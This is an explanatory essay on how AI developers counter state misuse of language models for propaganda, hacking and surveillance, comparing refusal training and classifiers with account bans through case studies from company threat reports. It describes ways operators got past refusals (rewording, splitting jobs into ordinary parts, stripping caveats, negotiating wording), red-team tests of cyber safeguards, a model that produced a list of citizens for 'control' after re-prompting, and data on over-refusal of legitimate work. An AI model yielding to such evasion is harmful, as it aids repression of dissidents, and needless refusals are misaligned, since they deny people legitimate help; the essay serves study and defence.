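# Banning Accounts and Training Models to Refuse: Two Defences Against State Misuse of AI

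## How states misuse AI models, and where a company can intervene

State misuse of AI is the use of AI models for covert propaganda, hacking or repression by governments, their contractors, or groups working in a government's interest. The best-documented cases involve large language models, which produce text and computer code on request, particularly those of three American companies: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). These models run on servers the companies control, so a company has a chance to intervene each time someone uses its model. The developer of an open-weight model does not, because anyone can download the model and run it themselves.

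The companies forbid these uses and enforce the prohibition in two main ways. The first is refusal training, which teaches the model which requests to decline, in whole or in part. The second is account-level enforcement, in which investigators study behaviour over time to identify the accounts that belong to an operation, ban them and try to block their return.

A model deciding whether to refuse has little information beyond the current conversation, while an investigator may have months of history from many accounts. The difference matters because much of what state operators ask for looks innocuous. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers, like other users, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting. A dual-use request is one whose text is the same whether its purpose is legitimate or harmful. For example, a propaganda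 office and a journalism student may send identical requests to translate the same article.

### Propaganda, hacking and surveillance

Three activities recur in the companies' public reports. One is the influence operation, a deceptive effort to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one in which a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French news that a local radio station broadcast as its own. The operator also had Claude draft staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and score the staff's articles to help decide whom to dismiss. Some operations rely on a model much less. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank, the International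 Burke Institute, which the operators promoted with social media posts from ChatGPT. The institute's website relied more on copying, and 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked there came from elsewhere on the internet.

In a cyber operation, attackers break into other people's computers and networks, usually to steal information. Anthropic found that one Russian-speaking espionage group used Claude to run phishing campaigns against Ukrainian and other European governments and to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Other state hackers use models more for research. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and to check whether attack code for them worked.

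Most of the surveillance in these reports targets a government's critics at home and abroad. A local state security bureau in China used Claude to write daily briefings on overseas dissidents, and asked it for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. An Iranian unit used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets that picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Operators also use the model to build surveillance tools. In Mali, a single consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks.

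A single operation can also combine several of these activities. Anthropic describes a Chinese operator who profiled Uyghurs in Syria, offered people there money for information on Uyghur armed units, and planned campaigns of mass complaints and automated posts against Uyghur journalists abroad. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies. In many cases, the model does work that once required a staff of translators, analysts, programmers or sub-editors. This makes it hard for companies to intervene, because they sell the same translation and programming help to everyone else.

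### State organs, contractors and aligned groups

An operation called "Chinese" or "Russian" may be the work of several kinds of actor. A state organ is a ministry, police force or intelligence service whose own staff use the model, like the bureau that asked about the Vancouver march. A contractor is a private firm or individual working for a government client. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026; PRC stands for People's Republic of China) traced a campaign against American data centres to what was likely the social media team of a private Chinese technology company, working for provincial governments.

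The loosest label is "state-aligned": the work serves a government's interest, but the evidence does not show who ordered it. OpenAI's report also covers accounts whose users wrote in the vocabulary of China's public security system and called their fake commenters a "water army". OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. "State-linked actor" covers state organs, contractors and aligned groups. Some firms do not fit even this broad term. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Much of the output suited the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic found no sign that any government directed the work.

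Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation. Companies attach a confidence level to it, often low, medium or high, because they usually have clues rather than proof. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the users of a few accounts wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy, but prompted the model in the simplified characters used in mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours. Such clues support a phrase like "likely originated in China" but don't identify the users' employer.

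The strength of evidence can also differ between claims about the same case. Anthropic has high confidence that two clusters of accounts behind a Chinese monitoring operation belong to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor is a contractor rather than a state body. It has low confidence that the operator who pursued Uyghurs in Syria is a contractor. Anthropic no longer treats skill as a reliable sign of state involvement. Few groups outside government could once mount a large intrusion campaign, but a lone operator with an AI model can now do the work of a team.

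A company can ban an account without being certain who is behind the operation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company's investigators work, says they attribute activity only "where the evidence allows". Running a network of fake news sites breaks the rules regardless of who is paying for it, so Anthropic could ban LKM without learning who its customers were.

### The path of a request

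Suppose an employee of a propaganda contractor wants fifty short comments in the voices of ordinary Americans. Companies arrange their defences differently, but on a hosted service they apply in roughly the following order.

The service checks where the connection comes from and, at sign-up, may ask for a phone number or payment details. OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, and Anthropic blocks Iran. These checks screen users by who they are, but crudely, because a block on Iran applies to a dissident in Tehran as much as to a propaganda office. They are also weak. The Chinese and Russian operators in OpenAI's reports used VPNs, which route a connection through another country, and the Iranians Anthropic caught used both VPNs and foreign phone numbers.

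Anyone who gets through has an account, which lets the company connect each request with earlier ones and so judge the actor behind them. The company can't reliably make this connection when one person uses many accounts (an operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29) or buys access from a proxy reseller, a service that sells use of a model through accounts or keys it controls and hides the real user.

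The next checks are on the text. A classifier is a separate system that scores prompts, outputs or the model's internal signals, and it can block an exchange or flag an account. A classifier may score the prompt before the model answers. The model can then answer, refuse or answer only in part. When one user in OpenAI's June 2026 report asked for a concept for a system to monitor "key persons" on social media, ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. A classifier may then score the answer, in case an innocent-looking prompt has led to harmful output. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* lists the same kinds of protection for Gemini: classifiers, protections inside the model, and the disabling of accounts.

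The prompt classifier, the model and the output classifier each check one request at a time, though a flag also counts against the account. The fifty comments could well pass all three. In the data-centre campaign, ChatGPT wrote comments of this kind, complaining about electricity prices.

The company then logs the exchange, so investigators can later judge the actor by looking at the request alongside everything else the account has done. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach that "focuses on patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Fifty comments about electricity bills prove little on their own, but they are stronger evidence of misuse when the same account also asks for help with a work report, in Chinese, on keeping fake Facebook profiles active, as accounts in the data-centre campaign did.

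If the investigators find the pattern convincing, they ban the accounts. They may also share indicators, meaning the domains, addresses, account names or habits that others can use to recognise the operation. Because a ban applies to the actor, it blocks harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The operator can then move to another account, provider or model, which is known as displacement.

A refusal or a block takes effect before the user receives anything, while a ban may come after weeks or months of use. A ban can still come early in an operation, however. A social media company usually sees propaganda once it is circulating, whereas Anthropic may see the operators planning the campaign and writing the material. Anthropic can't see what happens to the content after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public sources and other companies' data to learn how far the content spread.

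### The Breakout Scale

The usual measure of that distance comes from *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), a paper published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It sorts influence operations into six categories based on how many platforms and communities the content reaches and whether people with large audiences pick it up, all of which outsiders can observe. Most of the operations that AI companies have rated fall in the lower half of the scale. OpenAI reported its first high-impact cases in October 2026, rating one campaign a 4 and the other a 5 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*).

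| Category | Where the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The Chinese campaigns against US data centres and tariffs (OpenAI) |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | LKM's fake news sites and their matching X accounts (Anthropic) |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute, at the lower end (OpenAI) |
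| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream media | The radio operation in Bangui (Anthropic) |
| Five | Amplification by celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people | One of the two campaigns of October 2026 (Johnson) |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | – |

An operation can reach a high category for reasons other than its use of AI. The Bangui operation reached Category Four because it had a radio station. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian campaign of October 2026 ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for. OpenAI found that some posts from a single AI-written batch drew tens of thousands of views while others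 drew almost none, and attributed the difference largely to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

The scale fits some operations badly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* describes it as appropriate for campaigns that try to go viral, but limited for those that don't seek wide exposure. One operation, which Anthropic tied with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, ghost-wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. The testimony was aimed at diplomats, but the operation's Category Three rating is based on its social media activity. The scale also doesn't apply to hacking or surveillance. For cyber operations, Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", which is how much more harm an actor did with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth.

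### Public reporting since 2024

The current practice of disclosure dates from 14 February 2024, when OpenAI announced in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that it had worked with Microsoft to close the accounts of five groups: Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon from China, Crimson Sandstorm from Iran, Emerald Sleet from North Korea and Forest Blizzard from Russia. Their requests were modest. Forest Blizzard researched satellite communications and radar imaging, Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers, Emerald Sleet looked for experts on defence in the Asia-Pacific region, and all five wanted some help with code. OpenAI judged that GPT-4, its best model at the time, offered attackers only limited, incremental help beyond existing tools, and it promised to keep the public informed.

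In May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five propaganda campaigns, none of which seemed to have gained much of an audience through the company's models. In January 2025, Google published an analysis of the misuse of generative AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group updated it that November, reporting that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. Further updates came in February and May 2026. Anthropic issued reports in March, August and November 2025 and a much longer one in September 2026, which covers nine months and seven kinds of harm. OpenAI published reports in February, June, August and October 2026.

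These reports are a poor guide to how common any kind of misuse is. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and the reports omit operations that no company detected. The reports do show a change in how state hackers use models. In 2024, the hackers got help with scripts and translations. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's 2026 report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it stole.

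## What a model can judge when it decides whether to refuse

A language model does not refuse requests until its developer trains it to. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of one such version on running an influence campaign. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second risk tier for manipulation, though the targets were simulated people and Anthropic calls the result inconclusive. Refusal training therefore has to teach the model when not to use an ability it already has.

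### How developers train refusal

Developers usually train a model to refuse in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate ideal answers to example prompts, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many more prompts, a separate reward model scores each answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model often learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Some developers have an AI model compare the answers, or score them against the clauses of a written policy.

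OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, also learn to consult the policy as they reason. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain how OpenAI makes the training examples. Each category of risk, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, has a written specification of what an answer may contain. The developers attach the specification to a prompt, tell a reasoning model to consult it, and record both the reasoning and the answer. A second model judges the answers and discards the examples with unsafe ones. The developers then train on the remaining examples with the specification removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall the policy unaided. In an example from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, a user disguised a request for untraceable ways to pay for a website by encoding it.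 The model decoded it, went through the relevant policy and refused.

Refusal training that gave the model only two choices, to comply or to refuse, made it sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI model, for the same technical facts about igniting fireworks in two differently worded questions. One read like an engineering exercise, and the other sounded slightly more like a plan. The model answered the first in full and refused the second.

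For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed the training to judge the answer more than the apparent motive. The model learns three responses: a direct answer, a refusal that suggests alternatives, and a "safe-completion", which gives general guidance but leaves out the details that would make it dangerous. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's helpfulness (*h*) from 0 to 1, another scores its safety (*s*) from 0 to 1, and the final reward is the product:

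*r = h × s*

In a made-up example, a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general guidance scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training pushes the model towards general guidance. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice on a crime, and it is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it refuses users who say they want to do harm, even if the information is harmless.

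Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's traffic. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also compared a pair that differed only in safety training. In that comparison, the method improved safety on dual-use prompts and made little difference on malicious ones.

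These gains probably matter more for hacking than for propaganda. A safe-completion works by leaving out dangerous detail, but a fake comment about electricity prices contains none and is harmful because of who posts it and under what name.

Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and tests the result with prompts that clearly break Anthropic's rules, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of these prompts through the API, which programmers use to build a model into their own software, and to 99.53% on Anthropic's own website. The rates differ because the website's system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, includes safety instructions. A contractor who builds a tool on the API writes the tool's system prompt, so the API figure better indicates how the model would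 respond there. Anthropic ran both tests without the classifiers and monitoring that it adds in production.

### Refusals and classifier blocks

A user may get no answer because the model wrote a refusal, or because a classifier stopped the exchange regardless of what the model would have done.

Fable 5.1's protection against hacking shows how such a system works. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and picks out traffic that seems related to cybersecurity. That traffic goes to a second language model, trained on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks devised by automated testers, which uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. If it does, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over the request on most interfaces. With the previous version, Fable 5, the API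 refused flagged requests outright, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. An outsider who counts refusals through the API may therefore be counting these blocks along with the model's own refusals.

A developer can adjust a classifier without retraining the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. But a classifier covers only the subjects its developer chose. *Behold Mythos!* lists those for Fable 5 as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation (training another model on its outputs) and the building of advanced AI. The list doesn't include propaganda or the surveillance of dissidents, so in those areas Anthropic depends more on the model's own refusals and on its other monitoring.

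Like the model, a classifier judges one exchange without knowing who the user is, but its flag can later count against the account. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic also retains Fable data for 30 days, partly to catch abuse spread over many requests.

### What the conversation reveals

A model deciding whether to refuse can see the current conversation, the system prompt, any files the user has attached, and the results of any tools it has used. It may also have notes from earlier chats if the service has a memory feature. It normally doesn't have the user's verified identity, see what other accounts are asking, or know where the text will go. Users can say who they are, but the model can't tell from the statement whether it is true. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude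 Opus 5 does.

How much a model can tell about the purpose of a request depends on the request. A request to translate a news item looks the same whether it comes from a propaganda office or a journalism student, and the article may be accurate. An operator can have the model translate a true story and then post the translation under a misleading headline that was not in the request.

A request to polish a work report can reveal its purpose, because the report may describe the work. When accounts in the campaign against American data centres asked for help with a report on keeping fake Facebook profiles active, the text showed what the work was for. A model can refuse on that basis. The refusal would prevent little, though, because the fake profiles already exist and the operator can write the report without help, or remove the revealing lines and ask again.

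Web developers routinely write login pages, and attackers need them for phishing, in which victims type their passwords into an imitation of a site they trust. The Russian espionage group that used Claude against Ukrainian and other European governments had a phishing platform built to imitate government organisations. A request for an exact copy of a particular ministry's login page suggests phishing, though the ministry's own contractor might ask for the same thing. A request for a plain login form gives no such sign, and the attacker can add the crest and the deceptive address later.

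The model has more information when it works as an agent, using tools to carry out a long task. Anthropic reports that the same espionage group had AI run commands on victims' systems and harvest their passwords. A model doing that work has the target's name and the stolen data in its context. But it can't confirm whether the target agreed to a security test, which companies routinely buy and which involves many of the same steps.

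### Dividing a job into ordinary parts

An operator can also control how much of a job the model sees. Suppose, for illustration, that a model refuses an openly harmful job 90% of the time, so a request for the whole job succeeds 10% of the time. The operator then splits the job into eight ordinary-looking parts, and the model refuses each part 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all eight parts pass is 0.95^8, or about 66%.

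Independence is a strong assumption, but the chance of getting all eight parts remains high without it. If the model refuses each part 5% of the time, that chance is at least 60% (when no two refusals ever coincide) and at most 95% (when they always do). The bigger problem with the assumption is that it obscures the possibility that the refusal rate changes as the job goes on. Within one conversation, the model can still see the earlier parts, so the purpose becomes easier to infer. If the refusal rate is 5% for the first four parts and 30% for the last four, the chance of getting everything drops to about 20%. When the parts are spread over separate conversations or accounts, the model can't see the earlier ones.

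The calculation also assumes that the operator can make every part look ordinary. If one of the eight is still so plainly harmful that the model refuses it 90% of the time, the operator's chance of success falls to 7%, which is lower than the chance from asking for the whole job at once. By contrast, a second, independent try at each part in the original example raises the chance to 98%, though every attempt adds to the account's record.

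Tests of Fable 5.1 suggest that hacking often contains a part that is hard to disguise. Trajectory Labs, a firm working for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce working attacks on publicly documented software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational, which Anthropic's policy permits. Six sessions produced no working attack, and in the other four the testers succeeded only by using a second, weaker model for the steps that turned the material into a working attack. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results alone, in which case Fable 5.1 contributed little.

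Propaganda work seems easier to divide into legitimate and deceptive parts. Anthropic tests for this with 16 scenarios, each run in ten conversations. Another Claude model plays a user who gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. Many of the tasks look routine, such as debugging code, classifying posts or editing copy, and even partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as a failure. The model helped with a social media campaign's legitimate messaging. It declined to write the coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look independent, though a contractor's staff could produce both by hand.

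Reviewers of Anthropic's longer test conversations found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The simulated propagandists were also easier to catch than a careful operator would be, because the test required them to reveal their purpose eventually.

### The argument that safety is not a model property

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the general form of this problem in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their argument about misuse runs roughly as follows:

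1. Whether a piece of help is harmful usually depends on its context: who wants it, what they will combine it with and where it will go.
2. The model lacks much of that context, and a malicious user can withhold it.
3. The model therefore can't separate harmful uses of such help from legitimate ones. It can only give the help to everyone or to no one.
4. For most kinds of help, refusing everyone would cost too much.
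5. So the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

Their leading example is the phishing email. A message that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment is an ordinary office email. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. They make the same point about disinformation, citing research in which true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did, which means a model that wrote only true sentences could still help a propagandist.

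Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should always refuse to make them. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it because a model can't know whether the person in the picture agreed. Many developers refuse all nude images anyway, and they think that is a reasonable tradeoff. Premise 4 therefore has to be judged separately for each kind of request, by weighing what would be lost if a model refused every request of that kind.

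The middle premises have weakened somewhat since 2024. Premise 2 is less true of a model that carries out an intrusion itself than of one that writes a single email. Premise 3 overlooks partial answers, which can help a student while being nearly useless to an attacker when the danger lies in the details. Neither point weakens the argument much for translation, copy-editing or short political comments, where the model does the work in one step and there is no dangerous detail to remove. The argument still seems right to me, without much qualification, for the tasks that propaganda offices most often need.

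Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is much easier to identify a malicious account than to judge a single request. An analyst has a longer record to examine, may be able to compare the requests with a real campaign on social media, and can take time to decide, while the model has to answer at once.

### What refusal can still do

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), the main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is about emphasis, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't call model-level safeguards useless.

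A model can recognise some requests as harmful with little further context. Anthropic's influence tests include requests to create networks of fictitious citizens for use on live platforms and to profile dissidents and activists. Real operators sometimes state their purpose this openly. When the model refuses, the operator has to hide the purpose, divide the job or do that part by hand, all of which take time and some skill.

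Refusal also has practical advantages over a ban. It works on an account's first request, before there is any pattern for an investigator to find. It applies equally to unreviewed accounts, stolen accounts and accounts rented from a proxy reseller. It also doesn't require attribution, because the model can decline to write a fake citizen's biography without anyone finding out whether the client is a ministry, a contractor or an advertising agency.

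None of this makes refusal reliable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) says there is no foolproof way to stop people from using AI models for harmful tasks. But a model that refuses careless requests leaves investigators with fewer cases to pursue.

### The cost of refusing more

A developer can always make a model refuse more, but legitimate users then lose help they were entitled to. This is called over-refusal, and the best-documented examples come from security work. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

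A dispute in the summer of 2026 showed how closely the two kinds of request can overlap. The US government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that by the time access returned on 1 July, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. According to *Fable 6*, the request at issue was Amazon's "fix this code". Programmers routinely ask for this, and a model must find a security flaw before it can fix it.

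Anthropic narrowed the blocking in September. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which companies usually distribute. Anthropic reasons that defenders tend to have the source code and attackers often don't. The rule still prevents independent researchers from using the model to check commercial products whose makers keep the source code private. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive coding than Fable 5 did but more than Opus 5 does, and Anthropic says it chose to block more than Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is more capable.

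The blocking also affects people who do no security work. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, noted that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable lost the points because its cyber safeguards interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Most users will rarely notice the interruptions. In Anthropic's early data for Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. Organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for the current version of Mythos, which has looser safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

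The harm that mistaken refusals do to journalists and political campaigners is harder to measure. In Anthropic's test, Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign requests through the API and 0.34% of them on the website. But those requests were clearly appropriate to answer, and much political work isn't so clear-cut, because legitimate requests can resemble what a propaganda contractor would ask for. A reporter investigating a network of fake accounts may need the model to translate the network's posts, sort them by theme and explain how the operators built their personas. A campaign may want the same message in twenty versions for different groups of voters.

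A stricter refusal rule would mainly affect legitimate users. Suppose one in every thousand requests to translate political news came from a propaganda office (the figure is invented). A model that refused them all would turn away 999 other requests for each one from the office. If the requests are worded identically, the model can improve that ratio only with information from outside the text, however well it is trained to refuse.

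## What happened when state operators were refused

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 reports describe at least nine cases in which a model declined all or part of a request from an operator of this kind. Seven of the operators count as state-linked. The other two are a commercial vendor with ties to Istanbul and an Iranian malware developer for whom Anthropic names no employer. The companies usually explain what the operator wanted and what the model declined, but they say less about what the operator did next and very little about whether the refusal protected anyone from harm.

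### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

The most detailed case comes from OpenAI's February 2026 report. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

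The user's plan already had six parts. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi. They would email Japanese politicians, posing as foreign residents, to complain about her stance on immigration. They would use fake accounts and recruit local internet users to build pressure over the cost of living. They would accuse her of far-right leanings, and stir up anger at American tariffs to draw attention away from relations with China. Finally, they would spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

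ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing for a while. At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which covered five of the six lines, all but Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and had launched a set of hashtags, one of which meant "right-wing symbiont".

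The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators used the hashtag to look for it and found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, many from accounts created in late October. The accounts used memes to tie Takaichi to the far right or complain about the effect of US tariffs on Japanese farming. In November, a second version of the hashtag appeared, in more idiomatic Japanese. Some of the accounts using it also attacked Takaichi in English for suggesting that Japan could offer military help if China attacked Taiwan. None of this material seems to have come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators probably had another image model.

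Hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts. On the YouTube channel that the investigators examined, no version of the campaign's video had more than four views by 28 November. Posts on X and Pixiv typically drew no reactions, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv reached 108 views. These figures probably miss part of the campaign, because the user estimated that platforms had taken down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days.

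The user's other reports suggest a simpler explanation for this failure than the refusal, which is that the unit's campaigns normally went almost unnoticed. According to one of them, the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. The refusal also withheld less than it might seem, since the user already had the main ideas and wanted help refining them.

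The Takaichi campaign was a small part of what the user called "cyber special operations". The status reports describe 300 operators in one province, equivalent teams in others, thousands of fake accounts, and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI could match some claims to public evidence. The operators said they had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023. They also said they had provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. When OpenAI looked in late November, X had restricted Hui's account. Other claims could not be checked, such as one that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident about public statements. The reports also mention locally run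 Chinese models, so ChatGPT was only one of the operators' tools.

The title of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) is only partly accurate. ChatGPT refused to help with a user's plan, but it edited the same user's status reports on those operations. Whether it should have refused the editing too is a harder question, because OpenAI learned most of what it knows about the programme from those reports. If ChatGPT had refused to edit the first report, the user would probably not have submitted another.

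### Two partial refusals in June 2026

Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li, is a Chinese dissident who circulates protest footage and censored news from China on X. He was a target of the "cyber special operations" and appeared again four months later in OpenAI's June 2026 report. According to the report, the team behind the campaign against American data centres asked ChatGPT for public information about Li and for short comments insulting him. The models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks.

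OpenAI does not say whether the team reworded the request or wrote the insults some other way. The team also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and it used ChatGPT for routine text processing, such as extracting usernames and formatting them for a worksheet. The refusal probably hindered the team little, because people whose job is to harass a Chinese dissident can write a one-line insult in Chinese themselves. Automating dozens of accounts, by contrast, takes some skill.

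A user in the report's other group, which criticised US tariffs, asked ChatGPT for a system to monitor "key persons". It was meant to scrape "harmful" posts, download videos for analysis and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT answered only in part, with about 500 words that covered storing the data but not collecting it, much like a safe-completion.

It is unclear how much the omission hindered the user. In Anthropic's Uyghur case, the operator used separate infrastructure to extract messages in bulk, then brought them to Claude for analysis. A model that leaves out the collection step may therefore be withholding something the operator already has.

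The group that criticised tariffs also used ChatGPT to write large batches of comments, some of which repeated antisemitic tropes or harassed Chinese dissidents. OpenAI does not explain why ChatGPT wrote these comments but declined to attack Li for another group. The reason could be the wording of the requests, the version of the model or chance.

### Operators who reworded the request

Anthropic's September 2026 report has the clearest example of a refusal that did not last. A police academy student in China asked Claude to turn source material into a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused, but when the student prompted it again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The measures included intercepting people before they could petition the authorities, summoning them for coercive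 questioning, and closely monitoring their movements and communications.

Anthropic judges that Claude was right to refuse at first and that further prompting overcame the refusal. It banned the account but does not report what happened to the ten people on the list, so there is no visible sign that the first refusal made a difference to them. The student's account was one of three linked cases, and in another of them Claude complied across many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

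In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator who supplied the Bangui radio station asked Claude to name real individuals as militants, to prompt security action against them. Claude refused this request, which Anthropic describes as the operation's most aggressive. The operator then switched to stories framed around anonymous sources. Anthropic does not say whether these stories still pointed to identifiable people, so the refusal may have removed the part most likely to get someone arrested or killed, or it may have changed only the attribution. The station kept broadcasting the operation's other material, and Anthropic removed the account after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner.

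The same operator got around a milder objection even more easily. When Claude pointed out that the scheme for scoring the station's staff was politically weighted, the operator relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scoring. In an operation tied to Russian state media, Claude marked certain claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. A warning is a weaker safeguard than a refusal because the operator already has the text and only needs to remove the warning.

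The bargaining lasted longer in the Malaysian case. Anthropic found clear links between an election-manipulation platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The platform ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site, and used census and electoral data to sort voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The operators also wanted dossiers accusing an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations of wrongdoing. Claude did its own research and found nothing to corroborate allegations against named people.

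Claude refused or partly refused at several points. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that openly suggested a psychological operation. The operators negotiated more innocuous wording and kept working towards the same capability. When operators negotiate like this, a refusal can help them a little by showing which words to change.

Anthropic removed the account and rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, with no evidence that it had reached authentic communities. The case fits the "state-linked" label poorly. One request was for a million artificial views on the sitting prime minister's account, and the operators tried to win a contract with the national communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they succeeded.

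### Operators who kept the parts that passed

Operators often did not need to reword refused requests, because the model would do most of the work without them. The Chinese operator who tried to recruit people to inform on Uyghur armed units in Syria used Claude at nearly every stage. Claude declined several of the most severe requests, including help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic does not say how the operator responded to those refusals, but the recruitment continued.

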